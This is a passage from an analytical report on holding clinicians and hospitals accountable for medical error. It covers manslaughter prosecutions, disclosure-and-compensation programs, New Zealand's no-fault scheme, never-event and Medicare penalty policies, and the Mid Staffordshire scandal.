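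The GMC review received about 750 written submissions and held workshops with some 250 people. Many doctors said they had become unwilling to write reflections, the notes on their own practice that trainees keep as part of their learning, because a court or regulator might use them. Some described practising defensively. Most of this evidence is testimony from people who chose to respond, so it shows that the fear was real but not how common it was. In a British Medical Association survey, 57% of ethnic minority doctors and 48% of white doctors said they would be afraid of blame or other adverse consequences if they raised concerns. These figures do not measure how many concerns doctors kept to themselves.

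American evidence about Vaught's conviction has the same limitation because it consists of predictions. AONL's *Kentucky law decriminalizes medical errors*, from an association of nursing leaders, describes a worry that nurses would report fewer errors and cooperate less with investigations. The Kentucky Nurses Association warned of staff shortages, according to the law firm DBL Law.

To test these predictions, researchers would have to compare behaviour before and after each case, preferably with an unaffected group. That would be difficult for reflective writing because trainees must write reflections to progress, so the number of entries could hold steady while the contents became less honest. Effects on staffing would also be hard to isolate, because Vaught was convicted in 2022, when hospitals were already losing nurses after two years of the pandemic. The broader finding that staff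 report more where they feel safe makes a chilling effect plausible, but these predictions do not show how large it was.

Scotland is a rough comparison. To convict a doctor of culpable homicide there, prosecutors must show total indifference to the danger or reckless disregard of it. Hamilton's team identified no Scottish doctor convicted over medical care, and many of the worries they heard elsewhere did not seem to arise in Scotland. They did not compare how openly doctors in the two countries reported mistakes.

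### What changed in the law

The government had commissioned a faster review from the surgeon Norman Williams, who reported in June 2018. He wanted investigators to understand that the offence covers only "truly exceptionally bad" performance and to consider system failures alongside individual actions. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson, he also recommended that a conviction should not mean automatic removal from the medical register, and that the GMC should lose its powers to appeal against tribunal decisions and to demand doctors' reflective notes. Ministers accepted the recommendations, but in June 2019 Hamilton's team was still urging the government to bring forward wider reform of medical regulation, which successive governments had acknowledged was necessary.

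Hamilton's remit did not allow him to propose changes to the offence. His most useful recommendation on accountability was that when a doctor is under investigation for manslaughter, an outside authority should examine the department where the doctor worked. He also called for legal protection for reflective notes, which prosecutors can still obtain. His team found no record of a healthcare provider being convicted of corporate manslaughter, because it is very hard to prove that a senior manager's decision caused a particular death. His team did not want more such prosecutions, arguing that blaming managers would discourage candour just as blaming clinicians does. Police have since investigated leaders of the Countess of Chester Hospital over the deaths there.

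Vaught's conviction led the legislature of neighbouring Kentucky to pass *House Bill 159* (2024) unanimously. The law, which took effect that July, gives healthcare workers immunity from criminal liability for harm arising from the care they provide. It excludes gross negligence and wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct, although DBL Law called the immunity "absolute".

With those exceptions, the law might not have protected either clinician. Bawa-Garba's offence was gross negligence by definition. Vaught's jury found her guilty of gross neglect, which is a different legal term, but a Kentucky prosecutor could argue that the same facts amounted to gross negligence. The law should protect a nurse who makes an ordinary slip, but prosecutors would rarely have charged that nurse anyway. For the worst mistakes, a prosecutor and then a jury would still have to decide whether the conduct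 was bad enough to fall under an exception.

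## Disclosure and compensation for harmed patients

If early honesty with families can prevent some prosecutions, hospitals need a reliable way to provide it. Some American hospitals use a communication-and-resolution program, a standing procedure for disclosing harm, investigating it, apologising and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) describes the promises behind these programs. Patients harmed by poor care get an apology and a fair offer, patients harmed despite reasonable care get an honest explanation, and the hospital quickly acts on what it has learned. The hospital as a whole answers to the patient, who does not have to prove that a particular nurse or doctor was at fault.

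### How a program works

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality publishes a version called CANDOR (Communication and Optimal Resolution), and its *Implementation Guide for the CANDOR Process* gives the timetable. In the heparin case, the nurse would report the overdose as soon as she discovered it, even if she didn't know how it happened, because unexpected harm is enough to start the process. Within 60 minutes, a trained staff member would tell the patient what the hospital knew so far. Colleagues would support the two nurses, who might be badly shaken. Investigators would then have 30 to 45 days to find the matching caps, the shared drawer and the understaffed rota, and somebody would meet the patient again to give a full account.

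The hospital then has to decide whether the care was reasonable, which is a wider question than whether the nurse passes the substitution test. The nurse does pass, but keeping two strengths of a dangerous drug in one drawer with identical caps was not reasonable care. The hospital should apologise, offer compensation for the transfusion and the longer stay, and separate the vials.

If the patient had instead received the right dose and bled anyway, as some patients on heparin do, the hospital would still explain what happened. It would offer no money, though, and would defend the case if the patient sued.

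Sometimes the investigation traces the harm to one person. Hickson and colleagues describe a hypothetical 75-year-old man whose surgical team left a sponge inside him. The first review found that the team had been busy and had miscounted the sponges, so managers planned to retrain the nurses and audit their counts. When they went to apologise, the patient told them the surgeon had already blamed incompetent nurses. The managers interviewed the team again and learned that the surgeon had interrupted the count, shouted at a nurse while she held a phone to his ear, and refused her request to repeat it. Old files linked him to three earlier cases. His department chair had called him productive and important to the practice.

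The case is invented, and Hickson and Richard Boothman, who helped write it, have a stake in the approach. Hickson designed Vanderbilt's peer-message systems, and Boothman led the program at the University of Michigan. But the case illustrates a real weakness of systems reviews. The first remedies would have applied only to the nurses, and the managers looked further only because they had spoken to the patient.

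### From Lexington to Michigan

In the late 1980s, the veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, began telling patients about its errors and offering to pay for them. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) reports that nine years after the hospital began doing this, its total malpractice payments had moved from the highest quarter of comparable hospitals to the lowest. Few other hospitals copied the approach, perhaps because patients at veterans' hospitals bring claims against the federal government under a special law, and the doctors there do not face the same personal liability as doctors elsewhere.

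The University of Michigan Health System was a better test. From July 2001 it admitted fault and offered compensation whenever an internal investigation found a medical error. If the investigation found no error, the health system explained why and fought the claim. By February 2003 it had fully integrated the program with its safety work. Kachalia and colleagues compared 1,131 claims from before and after the change. The "before" column in the table covers July 1995 to June 2001, and the "after" column covers February 2003 to September 2007.

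| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| – lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| – other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| – compensation to patients | $16.64 | $6.90 |
| – legal costs | $2.26 | $0.88 |

Lawsuits fell by about two-thirds, but the smaller fall in other claims could have been due to chance. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95.

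The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan in the same years. The state had also capped some damages in 1994. The health system's actuaries had predicted a stable rate of claims, and the actual rate was more than 25% lower, which favours the program. But a forecast is weaker evidence than a comparison hospital, and Boothman co-wrote the study. The evidence that disclosure did not increase claims or costs is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced them.

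The table also shows that lower payments to patients accounted for $9.74 of the $11.13 reduction in costs per $1,000 of revenue. The number of paid claims fell from 53.2 a year to 31.7, and the share of closed claims that ended in payment fell from 50.5% to 42.8%. Kachalia and colleagues suggested several harmless explanations, including fewer injuries, patients who were satisfied with an honest apology, and the hospital's refusal to settle weak claims. They also acknowledged that the figures might raise concerns that staff were not disclosing every error. A program meant to give patients what they are owed should be able to show that it does so, but the Michigan data are not enough to show this.

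Staff incident reports rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, even though managers could use a report to start a disclosure. However, the rise had begun before the program, and reports doubled in 2005 alone, which may reflect a change in how staff filed them.

### Massachusetts and the federal toolkit

Massachusetts hospitals, doctors and patient groups started a similar model in 2012, called CARe (Communication, Apology and Resolution). According to a summary by the safety organisation ECRI, *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) covered cases the program handled at two medical centres and two of their community hospitals between 2013 and 2015. Of the events that entered the program, 91% did not meet the criteria for compensation. The median payment for those that did was $75,000, and only 5%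 of all events led to a claim or lawsuit.

*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted the program with trends at similar hospitals that had not. This comparison gave it a stronger design than the Michigan study. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals, other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of them. The large savings in Michigan therefore look like the upper end of what a hospital can expect.

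The *Communication and Optimal Resolution (CANDOR) Toolkit*, published in 2016 by the federal agency AHRQ, came out of a $23 million grant program launched in 2009. The toolkit reports that 14 hospitals in three health systems tested it. AHRQ expects a hospital to need 12 to 18 months to introduce the process.

Many hospitals have not got that far, and some have tried and failed. Six hospitals and clinics in Washington State spent 20 months trying to run a joint program with a liability insurer. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, and her colleagues reported in 2016 that the participants resolved some cases but could not make the collaboration work. The insurer was too removed from patient care, senior leaders gave only passive support, some doctors did not take part and the parties distrusted one another. Michigan had avoided much of this because it employed nearly all its doctors and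 insured them through its own company, so a single organisation could investigate, apologise and pay.

A speaker from MedStar Health, which introduced CANDOR at ten hospitals from 2014, said such programs "remain the exception", according to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. When the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, took over the work, it counted ten organisations using CARe and seven preparing to join. In March 2026, Benjamin and Gallagher wrote in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that support for the principles was widespread but still few organisations had developed highly reliable processes.

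Medicare now asks hospitals whether they have an evidence-based disclosure program and whether they track its performance. The answers count toward a wider safety measure that scores each hospital from 0 to 5. Hospitals grade themselves, and they lose some of their Medicare payment only if they fail to report, according to the Betsy Lehman Center. The first scores, for 2025, were due in Medicare's October 2026 release (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). Patients can't tell from a score of 4 alone whether a hospital has a disclosure program.

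Some governments have made disclosure compulsory. England has a statutory duty of candour, and the Australian state of Victoria has a similar law. Benjamin and Gallagher summarise a study in which the Victorian law made disclosure more reliable but was hard to apply to complicated cases. They also worry that legal mandates encourage hospitals to treat disclosure as a formality.

### What patients thought of it

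Researchers have measured lawsuits more often than patients' experiences. A rapid review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, found five studies of communication-and-resolution programs and related apology laws. Three reported fewer claims and lower costs, but only one reported better patient satisfaction. None measured changes in patient deaths or illness, so whether these measures make care safer remains largely untested.

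The most detailed evidence on patients' experience comes from interviews that Jennifer Moore and colleagues published in 2017. They spoke to 30 patients and relatives and 10 staff at three American hospitals with communication-and-resolution programs. Eighteen of the 30 patients and relatives were positive overall and still used the hospital. Patients were most satisfied when staff listened without arguing, including when they discussed money. But 24 of the 30 said the hospital had told them nothing about what it was doing to prevent a recurrence. The sample was small, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse.

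More recent work is cautious. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (January 2025) says the programs may reduce the emotional impact of harm and restore trust. It also mentions a proposal to replace the word "resolution" with "reconciliation", because some patients never feel that anything has been resolved. Benjamin and Gallagher cite Learn Together, a British program that involves families in investigations. The program found that a well-meant process can add to a family's distress.

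### The hospital as judge

In a communication-and-resolution program, the hospital decides whether its own care was reasonable, and it pays nothing if it decides that it was. In Massachusetts, 91% of events did not qualify for compensation. This may reflect how broadly staff used the program, since most unexpected harm is not the result of bad care. However, outside reviewers judged a little under a quarter of adverse events at Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 to be preventable, a larger share than the 9% that qualified for compensation. The gap does not prove that the hospitals were lenient with themselves, because preventable harm and unreasonable care are different standards. An outside review of a random sample of refusals would be better evidence.

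Selective disclosure is harder to detect. Michigan chose not to record whether each claim began with the patient or with the hospital's own disclosure, so nobody can tell how many offers went to people who had not complained. A program also depends on leaders letting families hear bad news. Managers at the Countess of Chester Hospital did not do this while consultants were raising concerns about deaths there.

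Supporters reply that traditional hospitals are even less likely to tell patients about errors, and that a patient who distrusts a refusal can still sue. This is a fair answer for serious injuries but less useful for small ones, because few lawyers will take a case worth only a few thousand dollars.

Patients without a lawyer may also accept too little, because they often need money quickly and the hospital knows much more about what a claim is worth. The Michigan study provides little evidence on this, because it left out the 33 claims in which patients without a lawyer received less than $5,000, payments the researchers regarded as a way of restoring goodwill. In Moore's interviews, 16 of the 30 patients and relatives thought their compensation was adequate, and 35 of all 40 interviewees thought it helped to include the patient's lawyer.

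The better programs welcome lawyers. Lexington told patients they could bring one to the first meeting. In Michigan, when the hospital had admitted an error, many patients' lawyers began charging by the hour instead of taking a share of the settlement, which costs the patient less. In an experiment with hypothetical cases, Lindsey Murtagh and colleagues found that offers of full compensation did not make people less likely to seek legal advice, and made them more likely to think the hospital was trying to avoid a lawsuit. That suspicion may be partly right, since *Patients at the centre after a health care incident*, a review of hospital strategies, concluded that hospitals seemed to adopt these programs both to meet patients' needs and to avoid litigation.

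### Settlements that leave no record

The National Practitioner Data Bank is a confidential federal register that Congress created in 1986, partly to stop doctors escaping a bad record by moving to another state. An insurer or hospital that makes a malpractice payment on behalf of an individual clinician in response to a written demand must report the payment. Hospitals must check the register before granting a doctor privileges and every two years afterwards. Patients can't look up a doctor in it.

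A hospital that settles only in its own name does not have to report anyone. Michigan usually settled this way, and Kachalia and colleagues say reports naming its clinicians were rare as a result. Hospitals that employ their own doctors commonly do this, with or without a disclosure program, but a program that treats errors as the institution's responsibility gives them a principled justification for it.

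That justification is strong for the heparin nurse. The hospital caused most of the danger, and a future employer would learn very little from a permanent entry against her name. A payment, like a lawsuit, is a poor measure of competence. Kachalia and colleagues add that doctors may be unwilling to settle if each payment goes on their record, and patients would then wait longer for money. They also say that Michigan kept a full claims history for each clinician and reported it where required.

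The justification is much weaker for the surgeon in Hickson's hypothetical case. His hospital could pay the patient in its own name, so the next hospital would find no record of the payment in the Data Bank. Hospitals must separately report a doctor whose privileges they restrict for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, so there would be a record if leaders disciplined him that way. But if they send him for coaching and he moves away, his next employer may learn of the pattern only if someone at the old hospital volunteers it. A program could reduce this risk by settling in the hospital's name for system failures and reporting the clinician when its own review finds recklessness or a repeated pattern. Doctors would then have a reason to resist such a finding, as they do with any penalty.

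### New Zealand's two systems

In New Zealand, patients can receive compensation without the hospital first judging its own care. Since 1974, a public insurer, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation, has covered accidental injuries of every kind, and people with covered injuries generally cannot sue for damages. Until 2005, patients injured by treatment had to show either that a clinician had made an error or that the outcome was both rare and severe. The error test drew the insurer into arguments about fault, and Parliament removed it. Patients now have to show that treatment caused their injury and that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment.

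The heparin patient would qualify without anyone having to examine the drawer. The patient who bled on the correct dose might also qualify if the bleed was unusual enough, although Michigan would have offered them only an explanation. The corporation pays for treatment and rehabilitation, up to 80% of lost earnings, and a lump sum for lasting impairment. Awards are usually much smaller than a successful American lawsuit would bring. Because levies and taxes fund them, a hospital that harms many patients does not pay more and has less financial reason to improve.

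Complaints about individuals go to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent office that Parliament created in 1994 after an inquiry into unethical research on women at an Auckland hospital. The commissioner can investigate a clinician or an institution, find that they breached a patient's legal rights, and recommend an apology or a change in practice. In the most serious cases, the commissioner can refer a clinician to a separate prosecutor, who may bring charges before a disciplinary tribunal. The office receives thousands of complaints a year, and very few lead to a referral.

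Patients therefore do not need to accuse a nurse to get help with their bills, and accusing her does not increase their compensation. They do have to deal with two organisations. The insurer decides whether treatment caused the injury, so a patient can be paid without learning why the injury happened. To find out, the patient still has to rely on the hospital being open or make a complaint.

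## Never events and financial penalties on hospitals

In a communication-and-resolution program, the hospital judges its own care. Insurers and governments have also tried listing harms that should not happen and withholding money from hospitals where they do. A never event is a serious, largely preventable harm on such a list, such as surgery on the wrong leg. The hospital bears the cost, and nobody has to prove that a particular nurse was careless.

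### The American list

The term "never event" dates from 2002, according to *Never events*, a 2021 analysis by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch. The National Quality Forum, an American body that endorses standards for measuring healthcare, used it for a list of 27 "serious reportable events". The forum was responding to the Institute of Medicine committee's call for more systematic reporting and wanted events that were serious, largely preventable and easy to recognise.

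Some events on the list are stronger evidence of error than others. Surgery on the wrong body part is almost always an error, but a frail patient can die after a fall on a well-run ward. The American list also includes serious injury from a medication error, so the heparin patient's bleed could count as a never event in the United States. It would not in England, where the list covers only a few specified drug errors, such as giving strong potassium by mistake.

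The National Quality Forum could not fine hospitals, but Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, could refuse to pay. It began doing so a year before Wachter and Pronovost warned that payers would step in.

### No extra payment for listed complications

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for each stay, whatever the stay cost. It assigns the patient to a payment group and multiplies that group's weight by a national base rate. A serious complication can move the patient into a group with a higher weight, so before 2008 a hospital could be paid more if a patient developed a deep pressure ulcer during the stay.

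In 2005 Congress told Medicare to stop paying hospitals extra for certain conditions that patients develop during their stay, and the rule took effect on 1 October 2008. Hospitals must record whether each diagnosis was present when the patient arrived. If a listed condition developed later, Medicare ignores it when choosing the payment group. The list includes severe pressure ulcers, objects left inside patients, transfusions of the wrong blood type, injuries from falls, and infections from urinary and vascular catheters. In 2009 Medicare separately stopped covering operations on the wrong patient or the wrong body part.

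The base rate for operating costs is $6,848.98 for the year that began in October 2026, according to the Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*. Suppose a pneumonia patient has a weight of 0.9 without a major complication and 1.4 with one. These weights are invented, and the example leaves out adjustments for local wages and other costs.

| The patient | Weight | Medicare pays |
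|---|---|---|
| Has pneumonia only | 0.9 | $6,164 |
| Arrives with a deep pressure ulcer | 1.4 | $9,589 |
| Develops the ulcer in hospital | 0.9 | $6,164 |
| Develops the ulcer in hospital, but arrived with another major complication | 1.4 | $9,589 |

The hospital loses about $3,400 in the third row but nothing in the fourth, because the other complication already justifies the higher payment. Many older patients have several serious conditions, so the rule often doesn't change the payment. Using California records from 2006, Peter McNair and colleagues estimated that it would affect payment for only about 3% of stays with a listed condition and save about $1.1 million a year nationwide, a trivial amount for Medicare.

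### Did infections fall?

Grace Lee and colleagues published the best-known test in 2012, using infection counts that 398 hospitals or hospital systems had sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2006 and early 2011. Medicare's list included two of the infections, bloodstream infections from central catheters and urinary infections from bladder catheters. Pneumonia in patients on ventilators was not on the list, so it served as a comparison.

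Rates of bloodstream infections, urinary infections and pneumonia were already falling before Medicare's payment policy took effect in October 2008, and the policy made no detectable difference. The ratio of the infection rate after the policy to the rate expected from the earlier trend was 1.00 for bloodstream infections, 1.03 for urinary infections and 0.99 for pneumonia. None of these differed significantly from 1.00, which means no change. Hospitals with many Medicare patients, which had the most to lose, did no better than the others.

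Teresa Waters and colleagues reached a more favourable result in 2015. They used a national database of nursing quality to study nursing units at 1,381 hospitals from July 2006 to December 2010. After the policy began, the trend improved by 11% for bloodstream infections and 10% for urinary infections, but did not change significantly for pressure ulcers or injuries from falls. Waters's team suggested that hospitals had improved where they knew how to, since there are well-tested ways to prevent catheter infections but fewer to prevent falls.

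The two studies covered different hospitals and modelled the trends differently. Lee's study is the stronger test of the payment rule because it included a comparison with an unlisted infection. Waters had no such comparison, so her estimate would include the effect of anything else that reduced catheter infections at about the same time, possibly including the national campaign that spread Pronovost's catheter checklist. The rule might still have helped by drawing managers' attention to these infections, but a large effect from the financial incentive would be surprising with so little money at stake.

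Both teams avoided relying on hospital bills, which can mislead because the rule gave hospitals a reason to fill them in differently. Jennifer Meddings and colleagues found that hospital bills in Michigan seldom recorded a urinary infection as both hospital-acquired and caused by a catheter. In 2009 the rule reduced payment for 25 of 781,343 stays. A researcher who counted these bills would wrongly conclude that catheter infections had almost disappeared. The low count need not reflect dishonesty, because a coder works from the doctor's notes, and a doctor treating an infection may not write down that a catheter caused it.

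### One per cent from the worst quarter

Congress added a larger penalty in the Affordable Care Act. Since October 2014 the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program has cut Medicare payments by 1% for hospitals that score in the worst quarter on a set of safety measures. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* describes the current method, which weights six measures equally. One combines several complications found in billing records, and the other five cover infections that hospitals report to the CDC.

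For each measure, CMS calculates how far a hospital is from the average, with a positive score meaning worse, and limits the effect of extreme results. In CMS's own example, Hospital A's six weighted scores add up to −0.0782, which is below the cut-off, so the hospital avoids the penalty. One of those scores is 0.3246, which means Hospital A was almost two standard deviations worse than average on that measure. A hospital with one serious safety problem can therefore avoid the penalty if it does well enough on other measures.

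If Hospital A receives $100 million a year from Medicare for inpatient stays and its total rises just above the cut-off, it loses $1 million. The cut applies to all its ordinary Medicare stays, so the $6,164 payment for a pneumonia patient whose care was faultless falls by about $62. According to the California Hospital Association, the cut also applies to the extra sums Medicare pays hospitals for teaching and for treating many poor patients. A hospital far above the cut-off loses the same 1%, and one just below it loses nothing.

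The million dollars is a much stronger incentive than the $3,400 in the earlier example. But the ranking is relative, so about a quarter of hospitals will face a penalty each year even if all hospitals improve.

### Which hospitals lose money

Ravi Rajaram and colleagues reported in a 2015 study that Medicare had penalised 721 of 3,284 hospitals, or 22%, in the first year. The share was 17% among non-teaching hospitals and 62% among those with the largest teaching programs. It was also higher among hospitals that treated many poor patients (28%, against 20% for others) and among those with more complicated cases.

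Rajaram's team then gave every hospital a quality score from 0 to 8, based on characteristics such as its volume of patients, its accreditations and the advanced services it offered. Medicare had penalised 67% of the hospitals that scored 8 and 13% of those that scored 0. This large gap suggests that Medicare's score was partly measuring something other than safety, although accreditation and advanced equipment do not guarantee safe care, and large teaching hospitals may harm more patients.

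One explanation is sicker patients, since Medicare adjusts imperfectly for illness. Another is that careful hospitals look harder for harm. In 2013 Karl Bilimoria and colleagues studied blood clots after surgery, one of the complications in Medicare's billing measure. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least for clots recorded 5.0 per 1,000 operations, compared with 13.5 in the quarter that scanned most. Some of the extra scans were probably for patients at higher risk, but a clot that nobody scans for does not count against the hospital. Amy Edmondson similarly found that hospital units that were open about errors appeared to make more of them.

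In a 2019 study, Roshun Sankaran and colleagues tested whether the penalty made hospitals safer by comparing hospitals just above the first year's cut-off with hospitals just below it. The two groups had nearly identical scores, but Medicare penalised only one, so any later difference between them should mostly reflect the penalty. The data covered more than 15 million Medicare discharges from 3,238 hospitals between July 2014 and November 2016.

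The penalty was associated with 0.16 fewer listed complications per 1,000 stays, with a margin of error from 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more. Penalised hospitals averaged 2.72 per 1,000, so the study could have missed a reduction of up to about a fifth. Deaths and readmissions within 30 days did not change significantly either. The study gives better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it measures only the effect of receiving the penalty. If the threat of a penalty made every hospital more careful, those just below the cut-off would have improved too, and the comparison would miss that improvement.

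### England's list and its sanctions

England published its first never-events list in 2009, with eight types of event. In 2010 the government promised a longer list with financial penalties attached. By 2015 local commissioners, the NHS bodies that buy care from hospitals, were expected to withhold the whole payment for the episode of care after a never event, plus the cost of treating the consequences. Medicare's rule removes only the extra payment for the complication, so an English trust could lose far more over one patient.

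NHS England's *Revised Never Events Policy and Framework* (2015) allowed commissioners to waive the financial penalty if a trust had responded well or if losing the money would harm patient care. It also suggested agreeing a cap in advance, for example £15,000, because the payment for a long psychiatric stay could run to hundreds of thousands of pounds.

In January 2018 the regulator NHS Improvement removed the sanctions. According to its *Never Events policy and framework* (2018), it did so because people consulted had said the sanctions reinforced the perception of a "blame culture". The document gave no evidence of whether the sanctions had reduced the number of events. Hospital leaders remained accountable for never events and the response to them, and trusts still had to investigate each one.

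### "Wholly preventable"

The 2015 policy also changed the definition of a never event from "largely preventable" to "wholly preventable". An event qualifies only if there are strong protective barriers against it that every hospital should have put in place, such as a connector that will not fit the wrong tube. The policy excluded safeguards that rely only on one member of staff checking another, so the second nurse's check in the heparin case would not count as a strong barrier.

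Most of the never events that hospitals report do not meet their definition. HSIB analysed ten of its own investigations, which covered seven of the 15 types of never event. Those seven types accounted for more than 96% of the never events reported in 2018/19. HSIB found that the barriers against them were neither strong nor systemic, and recommended taking them off the never events list. It also asked the NHS to look for better barriers. The NHS replied that it knew of no significantly stronger ones it could commission work on, yet hospitals had to treat these errors as wholly preventable.

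In a consultation paper, NHS England (2024) sorted the events by their main safeguard. The strongest safeguards remove a hazard, replace it or design it out, while the weaker ones depend on people following a procedure. The table below combines that classification with HSIB's figures for 2018/19 and provisional figures from NHS England (2026). The last column covers only three months, April to June 2026.

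| Event | Main safeguard | 2018/19 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery or other procedure at the wrong site | Checks by staff | 207 | 44 |
| Object left inside a patient | Counting by staff | 104 | 20 |
| Wrong implant | Checks by staff | 63 | 13 |
| Patient connected to air instead of oxygen | Removing air flowmeters | 50 | 2 |
| Misplaced feeding tube | Checks by staff | 29 | 3 |
| Fall from a poorly restricted window | Window restrictors | 2 | 1 |

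By NHS England's classification, 89 of the 93 events in the latest quarter were of types that rely mainly on staff behaving correctly.

The clearest success is the reduction in air flowmeter misconnections. Staff sometimes connected patients who needed oxygen to a similar-looking outlet for ordinary air. NHS England issued an alert telling hospitals to remove nearly all air flowmeters and cap the outlets they no longer needed, and misconnections fell from 50 in 2018/19 to 8 in 2022/23. The error joined the never events list in 2018, but NHS England thought the alert was the more likely cause of the fall. That is hard to dispute, because staff cannot connect a patient to a flowmeter that has been removed.

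Annual counts of Never Events cannot show whether removing the sanctions in 2018 made care less safe. *What do NHS Never Events mean for patients?*, by the law firm Higgs LLP, reported 403 qualifying events for the year to March 2026, compared with 496 in 2018/19. But NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* dropped the removal of wrong teeth from the definition in April 2021, and several other definitions have changed too.

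### The position in 2026

NHS England's consultation received 864 responses. Of these, 8% wanted to keep the framework unchanged, 18% wanted to abolish it, 26% wanted to keep only events with strong barriers, and 48% wanted a new system that did not require events to be wholly preventable. Most respondents were NHS staff, who have their own reasons to dislike the label. But the 52 who identified themselves as patient representatives or members of the public also favoured a new system, according to NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework*. Some of those who wanted no change feared that the public would lose a way to hold hospitals to account.

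HSIB's successor now favours abolition, because events can still happen despite strong safeguards. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, wants a new process.

NHS England published the outcome in September 2025. It chose the new system and promised to spend about six months testing alternatives. It still described this work as a "discovery phase" in the data it extracted in July 2026. Until a replacement is ready, hospitals must keep reporting events on the 2018 list, but they face no financial sanction for them.

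The United States has kept both its penalties. The 2005 law behind the non-payment rule still applies, and Medicare's final payment rule for the year starting in October 2026 continues the 1% penalty, as the Virginia Department of Health noted in August. The consultancy McDermott+ reported that Medicare had added no measures to the program.

### Who ends up paying

A financial penalty can hold a hospital accountable for harm without blaming or dismissing individual staff, but the hospital may still pass the pressure down to them. Wachter had seen American hospitals do this to their own units and doctors. None of the four American evaluations examined how hospitals treated staff after a penalty, so there is no good measure of how often this happens.

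England's experience suggests that financial penalties are only part of the problem. Six years after the sanctions ended, NHS England still reported that never events brought intense scrutiny of the staff involved and could damage their careers. The definition probably contributed. If an event is officially "wholly preventable" and the main safeguard is a nurse counting swabs, people will naturally blame the nurse when a swab is left behind.

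A financial penalty makes most sense where only managers can buy or install the safeguard, as with window restrictors and collapsible shower rails. A hospital that has gone without them for years has either decided not to install them or failed to decide, and an inspector can easily check whether they are there.

Even then, never events need to be defined carefully. NHS Improvement's *Never Events list 2018* counts a tenfold insulin overdose caused by an abbreviated prescription only if the hospital has an electronic prescribing system, because the safeguards against the error are too weak without one. The reasoning is consistent, but it means that a hospital can keep this error off its record by not buying software that would help prevent it. If the sanctions still applied, only hospitals that had bought the software could be penalised for the error. A better rule would set a deadline for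 installing the system and penalise hospitals that missed it.

Another weakness of penalties based on reported harm is that hospitals do most of the reporting. In England, the trust and its commissioner agree whether an incident counts as a never event, so until 2018 a trust could lose money by reporting one. The 2015 policy tried to offset this by treating concealment more severely than the event. If a trust had missed or hidden a never event, commissioners could require its chief executive to explain the failure in public, and the trust could consider disciplining anyone who had deliberately concealed it. Those were among the few consequences in either country that fell on a named leader. A 1% cut comes out of the hospital's budget, which also pays for nurses, but a director who cut night staffing loses no money personally.

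## Mid Staffordshire and the attempt to hold hospital leaders to account

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients suffered gross neglect at Stafford Hospital, in the West Midlands. The neglect led to a national debate in England about what should happen to hospital directors whose decisions lead to harm. Parliament has since created a duty of candour, a fitness test for directors and new criminal offences. Ministers now plan a barring scheme, a legal list of people who may not hold senior NHS posts.

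### What happened at Stafford

Nurses at Stafford left patients in soiled sheets, sometimes for hours, and some relatives took the sheets home to wash. Meals and drinks were out of reach of patients too weak to get up. In the emergency department, receptionists with no clinical training decided how urgently new arrivals needed care. On one unit, nurses switched off heart monitors because nobody had taught them to use the equipment.

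Much of this followed from decisions by the board of the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital. In 2006 the trust set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, and it cut more than 150 posts. The directors wanted foundation trust status, which gives a trust more control over its money but first requires it to prove that its finances are sound. They did not properly assess how the cuts would affect patients. A review in 2008 found the hospital about 120 nurses short.

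Government targets added to the pressure by requiring the emergency department to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all its patients within four hours. Staff feared for their jobs if they missed the limit. Helene Donnelly, a nurse there, later described colleagues falsifying waiting times. She filed about 100 incident reports, which is what a no-blame approach is meant to encourage, but managers did little about them.

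Statistics published in April 2007 showed that Stafford's death rate was unusually high. The trust's leaders blamed how clerks had coded the records. The trust won foundation status in February 2008, and within weeks the Healthcare Commission, then the hospital regulator, began investigating the deaths. Newspapers later reported 400 to 1,200 excess deaths, the gap between the recorded deaths and the number a statistical model predicted. A large gap is a good reason to investigate a hospital, but it cannot show how many of those patients would have lived with better care.

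The health secretary, Andy Burnham, asked the barrister Robert Francis to hold an inquiry, which took evidence in private. Francis reported in February 2010 that the shortage of nurses was the main cause of the poor care, and that the board had put finance, targets and foundation status ahead of the quality of care. He also warned against using the death statistics to estimate how many people the hospital had killed.

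A new government then asked Robert Francis to hold a public inquiry into why the bodies supervising the trust had missed these failings. In *Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report*, Francis (2013) said the evidence came from over 250 witnesses and more than a million pages. He found that the regional health authority, the local commissioners and the regulators had each relied too much on others to check the quality of care.

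### Who bore the consequences

The 2013 report had 1,782 pages and made 290 recommendations. According to ITV News' *Key recommendations of NHS Mid Staffordshire public inquiry* (2013), Francis sharply criticised the board but did not blame any one individual or organisation. He thought that searching for scapegoats would encourage the false belief that removing a few people would solve the problem. James Reason made the same objection to the person approach.

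| Who | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| Nurses | Their regulator struck off two emergency department sisters in 2013 for falsifying waiting times |
| Doctors | Their regulator had struck off nobody by the time Francis reported in 2013 |
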